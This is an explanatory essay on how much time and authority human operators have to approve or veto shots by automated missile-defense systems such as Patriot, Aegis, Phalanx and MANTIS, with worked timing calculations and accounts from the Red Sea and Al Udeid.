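# Engagement time windows and the human veto in missile defense

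## What does the operator of a missile-defense system decide?

Air and missile defense means destroying aircraft and missiles before they reach their targets. A radar finds the incoming object, a computer works out where it is heading and whether an interceptor (the defender's own missile) can catch it, and a launcher or gun fires. Some systems fire only when an operator at a console presses a button. Others fire on their own unless an operator stops them, and the operator has from seconds to a few minutes to do so.

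Under the second arrangement, a person is allowed to stop a shot but may lack the time or information to judge it. What the permission adds in that case depends on what the machine has already determined by the time the person can intervene.

### Threats and defenses

A ballistic missile burns its motor early in flight and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile flies on wings like a small pilotless aircraft, and sea-skimming ones fly so low that a ship's radar detects them only when they come over the horizon. Rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs have short ranges and often arrive in numbers. Aircraft pose a different problem, because the one on the screen may be friendly or carrying civilians. Small drones are also hard to identify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), an American doctrine manual replaced by a 2023 edition, warns that many friendly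 drones carry no identification equipment and look similar or identical to hostile ones.

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) divides the defensive task into air defense, against aircraft and winged missiles, and ballistic missile defense. Some systems do both. Close-in guns, such as the U.S. Navy's radar-directed Phalanx, are a ship's last layer and shoot at whatever has come through the others. Aegis, the Navy's combat system, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles to protect the ship and others nearby. Patriot, which is carried on trucks, does a similar job on land against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, counts 18 countries that operate it. Dedicated ballistic missile defenses reach higher. The American Ground-based Midcourse Defense, for instance, is designed to hit long-range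 missiles in space.

The altitude at which a system intercepts missiles affects the operator's role. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) contrasts Patriot with Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is cluttered and ambiguous, so it is considerably more likely to mistake one object for another.

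### One engagement, step by step

Patriot is the easiest system to follow closely because the U.S. Army published the procedure. The field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine stages. The manual predates the upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, and the consoles and software have changed a good deal since, so the details below apply to the original anti-aircraft version. Later accounts describe a similar division of labor.

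The crew works in a truck-mounted shelter, the only part of the battery that is staffed during a fight. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two radar consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. In the 1987 scheme, one console operator started and monitored engagements while the other made sure the battery did not shoot at friendly aircraft. CSIS describes a slightly different split, in which the officer approves targets and checks them against the rules, and the enlisted operator executes the launch. A battalion control post, with its own director, coordinates up to six batteries.

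Detection is almost entirely automatic. The radar antenna stays still while the computer steers its beam across an assigned sector. The crew can narrow the sector, but the U.S. Army advised against this because it can only delay or prevent detection.

Once the radar has a steady return, the software opens a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. From then on, the crew works from a symbol on a screen and some numbers beside it. The battalion's computer compares the track with those from other batteries and merges the ones that seem to be the same object. An operator can delete a track or help the software sort out a jamming signal.

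Classification and identification come next, and they are easy to confuse. Classification determines what kind of object is being tracked, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, while identification determines whose it is. An error in classification can lead to an error in identification. If the software labels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, for example, the label implies that there is no pilot who could be friendly.

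The best-known tool for telling friend from enemy is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. If an aircraft answered correctly in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, Patriot's software labeled it a "true friend" whatever the crew had entered before. The lack of an answer is much weaker evidence and does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment may be broken, switched off, or set to the wrong code, and airliners have no military code.

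In automatic identification, Patriot's software therefore combined several clues. It added points to a track's score for friendly behavior, such as flying inside a safe-passage corridor, and subtracted points for suspicious behavior, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming. Every few seconds it converted the score into a label: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The point values differed between peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path could get a different label in each. An operator could overrule the label. When a reply in Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, came from a track marked hostile, the operator had to decide whether to relabel it a friend by hand.

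The U.S. Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster, more reliable and more consistent than people, as long as units set the criteria properly. Thirty years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that it reduces workload and saves time when the sky is crowded, but warned that it can also lead to friendly fire or shots at civilians, and can protect enemy aircraft by mistake.

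After identification, the software checks whether it may engage the track. This depends on the weapons control status, which commanders set for the whole sector or for particular blocks of airspace. In Patriot, friendly tracks were never eligible for engagement. Under "weapons free", the system could automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" it could engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it could not engage any track automatically, but the crew could still fire at a hostile one manually.

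For the tracks that remain, the computer works out how long the battery can wait. The central quantity is the time to last launch:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 50 seconds to meet it there, the crew can wait 40 seconds before launching. If the waiting time is zero, only an immediate launch can meet the target in time. If it is negative, the target could arrive before the interceptor. The engagement window is the time from first detecting a threat to the last moment at which an interceptor can still stop it. The decision window is the part of that time left for a person to decide, after subtracting the time needed for tracking, computing and launching.

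The software then ranks the threats in a queue, mainly by the importance of the place under threat and by urgency, and updates the order once a second. On the 1987 console, the displayed order did not change until the operator pressed a switch, so it could lag behind the computer's ranking. A blinking track number showed that the list on the screen was out of date.

The next decision is whether to engage. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator selects a target, normally the one at the top of the queue, and presses a button marked "engage". In automatic mode, the operator watches a countdown to an automatic launch. The countdown includes a review period, which the unit could set in advance from 0 to 30 seconds.

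Before launch, the software chooses a launcher, reserves radar time for guidance, and sends a final IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot. If the IFF equipment is not working, the system skips the check and continues.

Guidance is also automated. The original Patriot missile flew on commands from the ground radar, and near the target it sent its own measurements back to the ground computer, which corrected its course. The newer PAC-3 interceptor carries its own radar seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. Hawley lists aborting the missile in flight as the operator's last option. With the 1987 console, the operator could also destroy any missiles in the air by switching off the radar, but this dropped every track and ended every other engagement, so it was a poor way to correct one mistake in the middle of a raid.

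Finally, the software assesses whether the interceptor hit. The U.S. Army told operators not to change that assessment unless they had definite information about the target.

### Consent and veto

The operator mostly supervises the sequence, except at launch. The two modes differ in what happens at launch if the operator does nothing.

Under consent, the system fires only if a person approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Under a veto, or consent by default, it fires unless a person stops it in time, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers call the first operator "in the loop", because the process cannot finish without them, and the second "on the loop", because they supervise a process that finishes by itself. Hawley uses both phrases and insists that the two jobs differ in kind. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course,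 makes the same distinction between management by consent and management by exception.

Patriot requires a person to make the final launch decision in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. General descriptions tend to blur this difference. CSIS, for example, calls Patriot engagements nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring a person, which is accurate for semi-automatic mode but not for automatic mode.

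Whether a system requires the operator's consent or only allows a veto does not determine how much the operator thinks. An operator who presses "engage" for every track at the top of the queue is giving consent, but may be exercising less judgment than one in automatic mode who halts a launch for a good reason. Requiring consent has the advantage that the system does not fire if the operator is distracted or confused, whereas under a veto it does. Against a real missile, however, that makes the veto the better arrangement.

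### Who may fire

The operator of a missile-defense system often carries out decisions that others made earlier, with more time. These decisions are set out in the rules of engagement, the orders that specify who may fire, at what and under which conditions. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, the rules combine national policy, the needs of the mission and the law, and they matter particularly where a commander may not be able to reach higher authority.

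The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff also distinguish the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit a unit (to have it prepare, for instance by tracking and targeting the object) and the authority to engage. Permission to commit does not include permission to fire. The joint force commander holds engagement authority and normally delegates it to an area air defense commander, who may delegate it further. For Ground-based Midcourse Defense, it comes from the President. Hawley reports that in 2017 the Air Force kept engagement authority over all Patriot shots. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. But according to Hawley, after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force denied them any authority to engage, even in self-defense, and similar restrictions were still in place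 when he wrote.

Much human judgment goes into the system before any target appears. People drew the safe corridors, chose wartime or peacetime points, set the weapons control status and picked the length of the review period. A defender of automatic mode can fairly argue that these are human decisions, and better considered than any a crew could make during a raid. But the people who made them could not see the particular track, which the operator can see, at least as a symbol.

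### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can mistakenly shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, or it can hold fire on a real attacker, which then gets through. Soldiers call shooting down their own or allied forces "fratricide", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call an attacker that gets through a "leaker". The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that commanders trade one error against the other. They say that against many simultaneous attackers, possibly with nuclear or chemical weapons, it may be necessary to act on weaker identification and accept a higher risk of friendly fire.

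Bertuccelli puts rough numbers on the stakes: fewer than ten deaths if Patriot shoots down a friendly military aircraft, possibly thousands if it fails to launch at a real missile. A line of arithmetic shows where such numbers lead. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real attacker, *F* the deaths from shooting a friend and *M* the deaths from letting an attacker through. Assume also that the interceptor always hits. Holding fire then costs *pM* lives on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so firing costs fewer lives whenever

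*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With *F* at 10 and *M* at 1,000, the threshold is about 1 percent, and a crew applying it would shoot at nearly anything. But the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the track might be an airliner with 300 people aboard, it rises to about 23 percent. Few conventional warheads kill close to 1,000 people, and a smaller *M* also raises the threshold.

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better information about the track, so a human veto can do this only if the operator adds such information. Most of what the operator sees comes from the same radar and software that produced the recommendation. If the software has misread the track, the screen will probably show the same mistake. The operator can add information from a radio call from headquarters, a memory of which flights are due back, or a suspicion that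 the track is behaving oddly for a missile. All of these take time, and the last also takes experience.

Hawley doubts that a poorly trained crew provides much of a check on an automated missile-defense system, which he considers fully automated in practice. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he says nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience officials declare the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He does not conclude that the automation should be removed. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each shot themselves, and that operators who trusted the automation too little could do harm by holding it back.

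## How many seconds does the operator have?

An operator who wants to check a track against a radio call or a list of returning flights has to do it within the decision window. Its length depends on how far away the radar detects the threat, how fast the threat flies, and how much time the machinery and the interceptor need. For a low-flying missile, simple geometry is enough to estimate the window.

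### A missile coming over the horizon

The distance at which a sea-skimming missile comes into a radar's view is the radar horizon:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with heights in metres

The first root gives the distance from the antenna to the horizon, and the second gives the distance from the horizon to the missile. The constant accounts for the Earth's radius and the slight downward bending of radar waves in ordinary air (without the bending it would be 3.57). With an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the two distances are 18.4 km and 9.2 km, so the radar can detect the missile at 27.6 km at most.

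The window closes at the last useful launch point. An intercept right beside the ship would come too late, because the wreckage would still hit it. The keep-out range is the distance from the defended object inside which an intercept no longer protects it. Suppose it is 5 km and the interceptor flies at 900 m/s. The interceptor then needs 5.6 seconds to reach the edge of that zone, and the missile keeps approaching in the meantime. The ship must therefore launch while the missile is still farther out:

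last launch point = keep-out range × (1 + threat speed / interceptor speed)

For a missile at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, this comes to 6.7 km. For one at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it is 9.7 km. Radar, computer and launcher also need some seconds of their own, here 10. What remains is the operator's:

decision window = (detection distance − last launch point) / threat speed − system delay

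Against the slower missile, the operator has (27.6 − 6.7) / 0.3 − 10, or about 60 seconds. Against the faster one, the operator has (27.6 − 9.7) / 0.85 − 10, or about 11 seconds.

These inputs are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular ship. Real interceptors take time to accelerate, and a radar may need several looks to establish a firm track, so the actual window could be shorter. A rule that reserves time for a second shot would shorten it further, but an airborne radar would lengthen it by detecting the missile earlier.

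The faster missile flies nearly three times as fast as the slower one but leaves the operator less than a fifth as much time, because the system delay is the same for both. The delay takes up a seventh of the 70-second engagement window for the slower missile and almost half of the 21-second window for the faster one. If the delay were 20 seconds, the operator would have 50 seconds against the slower missile and about one second against the faster one.

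Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the sea-based part of American missile defense, said at a think-tank event published as CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that reaction time was among five design principles a 1973 briefing laid down for Aegis. He says even a delay of milliseconds can be lethal, because the target has moved by the time its symbol appears on the screen. The 850 m/s missile covers 8.5 m in a hundredth of a second. The system has to predict where the target will be, and small errors from the ship's navigation, the radar beam and the interceptor's flight affect that prediction.

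According to *The shield of the fleet*, a U.S. Navy article (Watermolen, 2025), the whole Aegis sequence from detection to engagement takes "seconds". Operators choose the weapon within that time, but the article does not specify how the time is split between them and the machine.

### Published response times

Some other systems have published figures. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defense systems and recorded their response times where they could find them. They define response time as the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. For five close-in systems, it was around six seconds.

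A companion work, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), lists the individual values. They are 6 seconds for the French Crotale and the British Rapier, 5 to 6 for the Dutch Goalkeeper, 4 to 6 for the Russian Pantsir-S1, and 3 to 6 for the Russian naval Kashtan-M. Germany's MANTIS, a gun system that protects bases, takes 4 to 5 seconds, and Russia's short-range Tor-M1 takes 5 to 8. The long-range Russian S-400 is the slowest on the list, at 9 to 10 seconds. By these figures, the 10-second delay in the example above is about right for an S-400 but long for a close-in gun.

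These response times measure how soon the machine can fire after detecting something, not how long a person has to decide. The decision window depends on how long the machine can wait before it must fire. The Goalkeeper's gun reaches about 2 km, so if a ship detects a 300 m/s missile at 27.6 km, the missile needs about 85 seconds to come within range, however quickly the gun can react.

The catalogue gives the distance for each step of a Phalanx engagement, but no response time. The search radar picks up the threat at 10 miles, the fire-control radar locks on at 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. The slower missile in the example would take about 43 seconds to fly from 10 miles to 2, including about 16 seconds between lock-on and firing. The faster missile would take about 15 seconds, including about 6 between lock-on and firing.

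Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack in six seconds. This question is right when a target first appears inside the weapon's range and the system is in automatic mode, because the gun may then fire as soon as it is ready. When the radar detects the target farther out, the operator also has the time it takes the target to come into range.

Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite, since they had to rely on marketing material, press reports and military websites. The Kashtan-M figure comes from the manufacturer, and the S-400 figure from a web page about a newer system, the S-500. The Rapier entry describes an operator who finds the target through an optical tracker and holds it in the crosshairs with a joystick before firing, which seems inconsistent with a measurement of automatic mode.

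### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, so the defender can detect it much earlier in its flight. Its speed uses up much of that advantage. For short ranges, a simple formula gives a rough flight time:

flight time = √(2 × range / *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The formula assumes a launch at 45 degrees, a flat Earth and no air resistance. It gives about four minutes for a missile with 300 km to travel and a little under two and a half minutes for one with 100 km to travel.

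The best accounts of how much time this leaves a crew come from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in late 2023. According to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, they were the first to fire ballistic missiles at ships. Cooper spoke to the CBS program *60 Minutes* in February 2024. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he says such a missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour and a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. The Palestine Chronicle also quotes him as saying that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact.

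Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS he has the same 9 to 15 seconds to decide, and that his ship detects the missiles one to two minutes out. His decision therefore takes 8 to 25 percent of the warning time. The rest presumably goes to establishing the missile's course and to the interceptor's flight, though Smith did not break it down.

Commander Jeremy Robertson, the captain of another destroyer, USS Carney, described the work in more detail after his ship came home. He said it takes "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, the crew has to establish whether the missile is inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody is out on deck when the ship fires. A CBS News article on the same Red Sea mission mentions another task, choosing the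 weapon. Robertson's figure thus seems to cover the whole routine, of which the decision to fire is only one part. He also stressed that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, who direct the fight from the ship's combat information center, and in the rest of the watch.

Cooper's 75 seconds apply to a missile fired from fairly close by. Some of the Houthis' missiles can reach targets about 300 miles away, and by the formula above a shot from that distance would take roughly five minutes. Crews sometimes had earlier warning. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, told CBS that his ships would detect a surveillance drone five or ten minutes before a missile attack. Crews can get to their stations after such a warning, but they can't tell from it whether a particular track is a missile or where that missile will come down.

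On land, the clearest account concerns Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar that Iran attacked on 23 June 2025. According to Fox News, Iran fired short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the defense three days later in his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025). About 44 soldiers had stayed with two American Patriot batteries when most people left the base. A lieutenant of 25 or 26 sat in the control vehicle as tactical director, next to an operator whose job was to announce an attack. They knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds, to either succeed or fail".

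A missile fired from 300 km away would be in the air for about four minutes, so Caine's two minutes probably begin at detection, not launch. They also have to cover tracking, launching and the interceptors' flight, so the decision window was shorter. Caine says the crews had "only seconds" for complex decisions. But the soldiers had a day's warning. Intelligence that morning pointed to an attack, and at sunset headquarters ordered the batteries to point north. This largely settled whose missiles they were before the first one appeared on the screen. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reports that American and Qatari Patriots defeated the attack and that neither country's forces had casualties. Caine acknowledged reports that something had got through.

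These are round numbers from senior officers who were praising their crews, and nobody has published a second-by-second record to compare them with. But the figures from the two captains and the admiral are close to one another, and are about what one would expect for a fast missile with a minute or two to go. Bode and Watts quote Hawley's claim that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and "time-limited" for an operator to take part in directly. Captains in the Red Sea did make a decision within 9 to 15 seconds, but it is less clear whether a yes or no at that speed amounts to taking part in the sense Hawley means.

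Intercontinental missiles leave far more time. A missile with a range of 10,000 km flies for about 32 minutes, if we assume a round Earth and ignore air resistance and the minutes of powered flight. Suppose that satellites report the launch after one minute and that computers need five more to work out the missile's course. Suppose also that the interceptor flies for ten minutes and has to meet the missile five minutes before impact. That leaves about 11 minutes to decide, and each extra minute of tracking would reduce this by a minute. If the interceptor had to hit the missile while the missile's motor was still burning, there would be almost no time to decide. Because engagement authority for the American system comes from the President, a chain of people has to confer within those 11 minutes.

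### Aircraft

For aircraft, the operator's time depends mostly on altitude. An airliner at 10,000 m clears the radar horizon at about 430 km, so the radar's own range limits detection. The calculation here uses a detection range of 150 km, an aircraft speed of 250 m/s, and a keep-out range of 30 km, since an attacker can release its weapons from a distance. With the interceptor and system delay from the first example, the operator has a little over seven minutes. If the same aircraft flies at 50 m, it clears the horizon only at 47.6 km, and the operator has 27 seconds.

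The ranges that manufacturers advertise can be misleading. The defense analyst Justin Bronk told Bode and Watts that these figures refer to large, sluggish targets, such as tanker aircraft, at medium to high altitude. The same system is likely to have a much shorter range against an agile aircraft flying low.

The crew may also have much less than seven minutes to decide, because an aircraft may not look suspicious until late. If it leaves its assigned corridor 60 km away, the crew may already have watched the track for several minutes, but only about 77 seconds remain. Unlike a missile, an aircraft may turn away or answer a radio call, so the crew has a reason to use as many of those seconds as it can.

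### Rockets and drones

Rockets and mortar bombs give very little time because people fire them from nearby. By the formula for short ballistic flights, a rocket from 5 km away lands after 32 seconds. If a radar detects it 5 seconds after launch, the system needs 5 seconds to respond, the shells fly for 2 seconds, and the intercept has to come 5 seconds before impact, then 15 seconds are left. From 2 km away, the whole flight lasts 20 seconds and leaves only 3. (Mortars often fire at steeper angles, which lengthens the flight.)

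The German military bought MANTIS to protect its bases in Afghanistan from attacks like these. According to Watts and Bode's catalogue, operators look at the air situation and decide whether to activate the system. Once active, it fires without further human involvement, although the operators can shut it down quickly if it selects the wrong target.

Drones are slow enough that a crew should have minutes to respond, but late detection can shorten that time considerably. A drone flying at 50 m/s and a height of 20 m comes over the horizon of an antenna 20 m high at almost 37 km and would need over 12 minutes to arrive. But a small drone reflects little radar energy, so the radar may detect it only at a fraction of that distance. With detection at 10 km and a keep-out range of 2 km, the operator has about two and a half minutes. A fast system cannot respond until it detects the drone. The catalogue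 gives the Pantsir-S1 a response time of 4 to 6 seconds, yet it also cites media reports that drone attacks destroyed up to nine of them in Libya in May 2020 alone.

The table collects these figures. Flight time runs from detection in the calculated rows for low-flying missiles, aircraft and drones, and from launch in all other rows.

| Threat | Flight time | Usual detection point | Time left for a person | Basis |
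|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 92 s | Radar horizon, 27.6 km | About 60 s | Calculation |
| Sea-skimming missile, 850 m/s | 33 s | Radar horizon, 27.6 km | About 11 s | Calculation |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile, Red Sea | About 75 s | One to two minutes out | 9 to 15 s | Cooper in The Palestine Chronicle for the flight time; Cooper and Smith in Rev for the rest |
| Ballistic missile against a land base | About 4 min from 300 km | About two minutes out | Under 120 s | Calculation for the flight time; Caine for the 120 s; detection point inferred from it |
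| Intercontinental missile, 10,000 km | About 32 min | One minute after launch (assumed) | About 11 min | Calculation |
| Aircraft at high altitude | 10 min | 150 km (assumed) | About 7 min | Calculation |
| Aircraft at 50 m | About 3 min | Radar horizon, 47.6 km | About 27 s | Calculation |
| Rocket from 5 km | 32 s | 5 s after launch (assumed) | About 15 s | Calculation |
| Small drone, 50 m/s | 200 s | 10 km (assumed) | About 2.5 min | Calculation |

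### Several targets at once

All of these times are for a single target. Druggan says people ask him what Aegis can do against a single threat when they should ask what it can do against a raid. He expects cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles (very fast ones that maneuver in the upper atmosphere) to converge on the same patch of ocean.

Suppose that *N* identical missiles appear at intervals of *d* seconds, that each one leaves a decision window of *W* seconds, and that one operator judges them one after another. On average the operator then has

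time per target = (*W* + (*N* − 1) × *d*) / *N*

If all the missiles appear together, *d* is zero and the time per target is the window divided by the number of targets. The operator has 10 seconds for each of six slower sea-skimmers, but less than 2 for each of six faster ones. If the six slower missiles come 5 seconds apart, the time for each rises to about 14 seconds. In a long attack, the time per target approaches the interval *d*, and the length of the window hardly matters. With a hundred missiles 5 seconds apart, the operator has five and a half seconds for each.

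The time window also limits how many targets a person can handle. An operator who needs 5 seconds per track can judge twelve of the slower missiles if they appear together, but only two of the faster ones.

In a mixed raid, the operator also has to choose which track to handle first. It should be the most urgent one, but that track may not have appeared yet. If a fast sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon when the operator needs another 5 seconds to finish with a drone, only about 6 of the 11 seconds the operator has for the missile will be left.

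The Red Sea crews defended against raids of both drones and missiles. Nieberg reports that USS Carney faced 19 threats on a single day in October 2023. On 26 December, the destroyer USS Laboon and fighter jets from an aircraft carrier shot down twelve drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles over ten hours. That is one target every 35 minutes on average, but the average doesn't show how busy the worst minute was, and the crew had to be ready to decide within a few seconds at any point in those ten hours. Another destroyer used its close-in gun to stop a cruise missile that had come within a mile, according to the CBS report. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers a mile in about five seconds.

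This division affects machines less because they handle many tracks in parallel. Watts and Bode's catalogue lists the Goalkeeper as tracking up to 30 targets at once and the S-400 as engaging up to 36. If an operator had a minute to approve 36 engagements one by one, each would get 1.7 seconds. More operators can share the work if they have a way to divide the tracks. Alternatively, an operator can approve the whole group with one decision and have the full window to make it. That works well when every track in the group belongs to the attack, but if the software has included a friendly aircraft, nobody checks it separately.

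## What happens if the operator does nothing?

An operator with less than two seconds per target will leave some targets undecided, and an operator with a full minute may do the same if they can't make sense of the track. The system then follows its default, which is to hold fire if it needs the operator's consent and to shoot if the operator only has a veto. In practice, the default can also depend on the type of target, its position in the sky, and how someone set a switch hours earlier.

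### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's software ranks the targets and works out when to fire in both automatic and semi-automatic modes. In the semi-automatic mode of the 1987 version, the console showed a countdown to the first moment when a shot had a good chance of hitting. The U.S. Army told operators to press "engage" after this countdown reached zero and before the time to last launch ran out. The battery did not fire unless they pressed it. Once the time to last launch had run out, the software moved the target below others of the same priority.

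When the battalion directed the fight in this mode, each shot needed two people. An operator at the battalion pressed "engage", which set off an alert at one of the batteries. An operator there had to acknowledge the alert and press "engage" again.

In automatic mode, a dash beside the countdown showed that the system was ready to fire as soon as the operator's review period ended. To prevent the launch, the operator could put a hold on the target, relabel it as a friend, or switch the area to weapons hold. A valid Mode 3 reply to the final IFF query also put the engagement on hold.

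In automatic mode, the system also fired some shots that a careful operator might have delayed. The software could predict that a target would disappear behind a hill before the interceptor reached it, but it did not postpone an automatic launch for that reason. The U.S. Army recommended that operators use their judgment in such cases and wait for a better shot.

A separate switch at the battalion combined the two arrangements. It let an operator approve a target early and have the computer order the launch at the right moment. It also removed any hold or cease-fire already on that target. After approval, the system would fire if the operator did nothing more.

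It is unclear which mode Patriot crews were supposed to use in the 1980s. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual lists automatic as the preferred mode because the Army expected future conflicts to be intense. Hawley recalls that units were not supposed to use it under the guidance issued when Patriot entered service in 1984. Both may be right, since the guidance could have changed in three years. Hawley also remembers a group within the Army that favored automatic mode, but his own team found in its studies that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly.

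His main complaint is that automatic mode was mostly "all-or-none", with few "decision leverage points" at which a crew could influence the firing logic. The manual describes many settings, but most of them determined in advance which tracks the system could fire at and how long it would wait. During a raid, operators could stop a shot or order one, but they had few ways to change how the software treated a doubtful track.

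The weapons control status provided a partly graded default, and weapons tight applied if nobody selected a status. However, the status relied on the labels "hostile" and "unknown", which usually came from the same software.

During the 2003 war in Iraq, commanders improvised another safeguard. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement. This restored a crude form of consent. Although "ready" sounds like a preparation to fire, returning a launcher to ready released the shot because the software was in automatic mode. A crew discovered this that year when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

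### Pre-set rules on ships

In the lower settings of Aegis, the computer takes over progressively more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the highest setting, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets pre-set conditions unless someone stops it.

The U.S. Navy calls such stored rules "doctrine", a word that usually means an armed force's general teaching on how to fight. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for manuals on ship combat systems, requires writers to explain how people enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select a system's automated reactions.

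A crew can set different defaults for two tracks on the same screen. Suppose it allows automatic fire only at tracks that approach the ship faster than 200 m/s, fly below 30 m and give no friendly IFF reply. An airliner at 250 m/s meets the speed condition, but the height condition excludes it. If the operator does nothing, the system will shoot at a sea-skimming missile that meets all three conditions, but it will not shoot at anything that flies higher until a person tells it to.

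Other shipboard systems can do this for several weapons together. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text for sailors who maintain fire-control equipment, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines reports from a ship's radars and other sensors. The system either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, responds itself. The response may include gunfire, missiles, jamming, decoys or chaff (clouds of material that confuse a missile's radar).

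In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, Paul Scharre, the defense analyst who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, objects to the argument that fully autonomous weapons are nothing new because Aegis already has a fully autonomous mode. He says the comparison would hold only if a crew switched its ship to "full auto-special", pointed it at enemy territory and got off. Patriot and Aegis have had accidents, but people are present and can take back control at once.

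A crew can limit how long a malfunction lasts. If it notices a wrong launch, it can switch the system out of automatic mode before the next target is fired on, even if it was too late to stop the first launch. On an unattended ship, the same error could recur until the magazine was empty. But the crew's presence helps the people in the first aircraft only if someone acts within the decision window.

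### Guns and rockets

In automatic mode, Phalanx finds, tracks and shoots at targets without waiting for approval. The crew can block or interrupt its fire with a hold-fire control. If they wait until the gun has locked on, they have only the 6 to 16 seconds worked out earlier to use the control. They can also apply the hold in advance, in which case the gun stays in automatic mode but will not fire until someone releases the hold.

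This makes official descriptions hard to interpret. Bode and Watts cite British military doctrine according to which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". They also quote a defense minister, who told the House of Lords in 2014 that Phalanx is one of the few systems that acquire their own targets, but that a human has to authorize weapons release. These statements are compatible if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorization, or if British crews normally used a mode that waited for them. The minister did not say which.

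Public accounts of Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets, are similarly unclear. Bode and Watts quote a 2012 Human Rights Watch description of Iron Dome and Phalanx, in which any human involvement consists of accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. Accepting the plan is consent and overriding it is a veto, so the description doesn't establish what happens if the operator does neither.

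The German MANTIS has a clearer default. Once activated, it fires on its own unless an operator vetoes the shot. Operators give consent only once for a whole period. A base under occasional mortar fire might leave the system active for hours, during which the friendly aircraft nearby could change several times.

### Command by negation

Navies use the same principle between people, under the name command by negation. A subordinate acts within the commander's general instructions and reports what is happening, and the commander intervenes only to stop or change the action. A commander who says nothing has therefore permitted it. Unlike in automatic mode, an officer makes the decision instead of software.

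In *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (2011), Williams, an American vice admiral, argues that commanders should plan ballistic missile defense centrally but leave execution to the units, because a ship may have an engagement window of "mere seconds". The ship's captain may therefore need to hold engagement authority. Williams accepts that strategic considerations may sometimes keep this authority at the highest level.

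Command by negation depends on the superior being able to say no. Williams worries mainly that the Navy's command of missile defense relies on communication networks with serious limits. If a link fails under command by negation, the ship can still fire, whereas a ship that needs approval for each shot can then fire only under whatever right of self-defense its orders allow. He recommends putting in place the means to stop missile-defense actions begun by other units, which suggests that he did not consider the existing means sufficient.

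There may also be no agreed default. Williams reports that after North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles over a weekend in July 2009, American commanders had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but none for shorter-range missiles aimed at other countries. A captain who received no instructions about one of those shorter-range missiles could not have known whether this meant permission or refusal.

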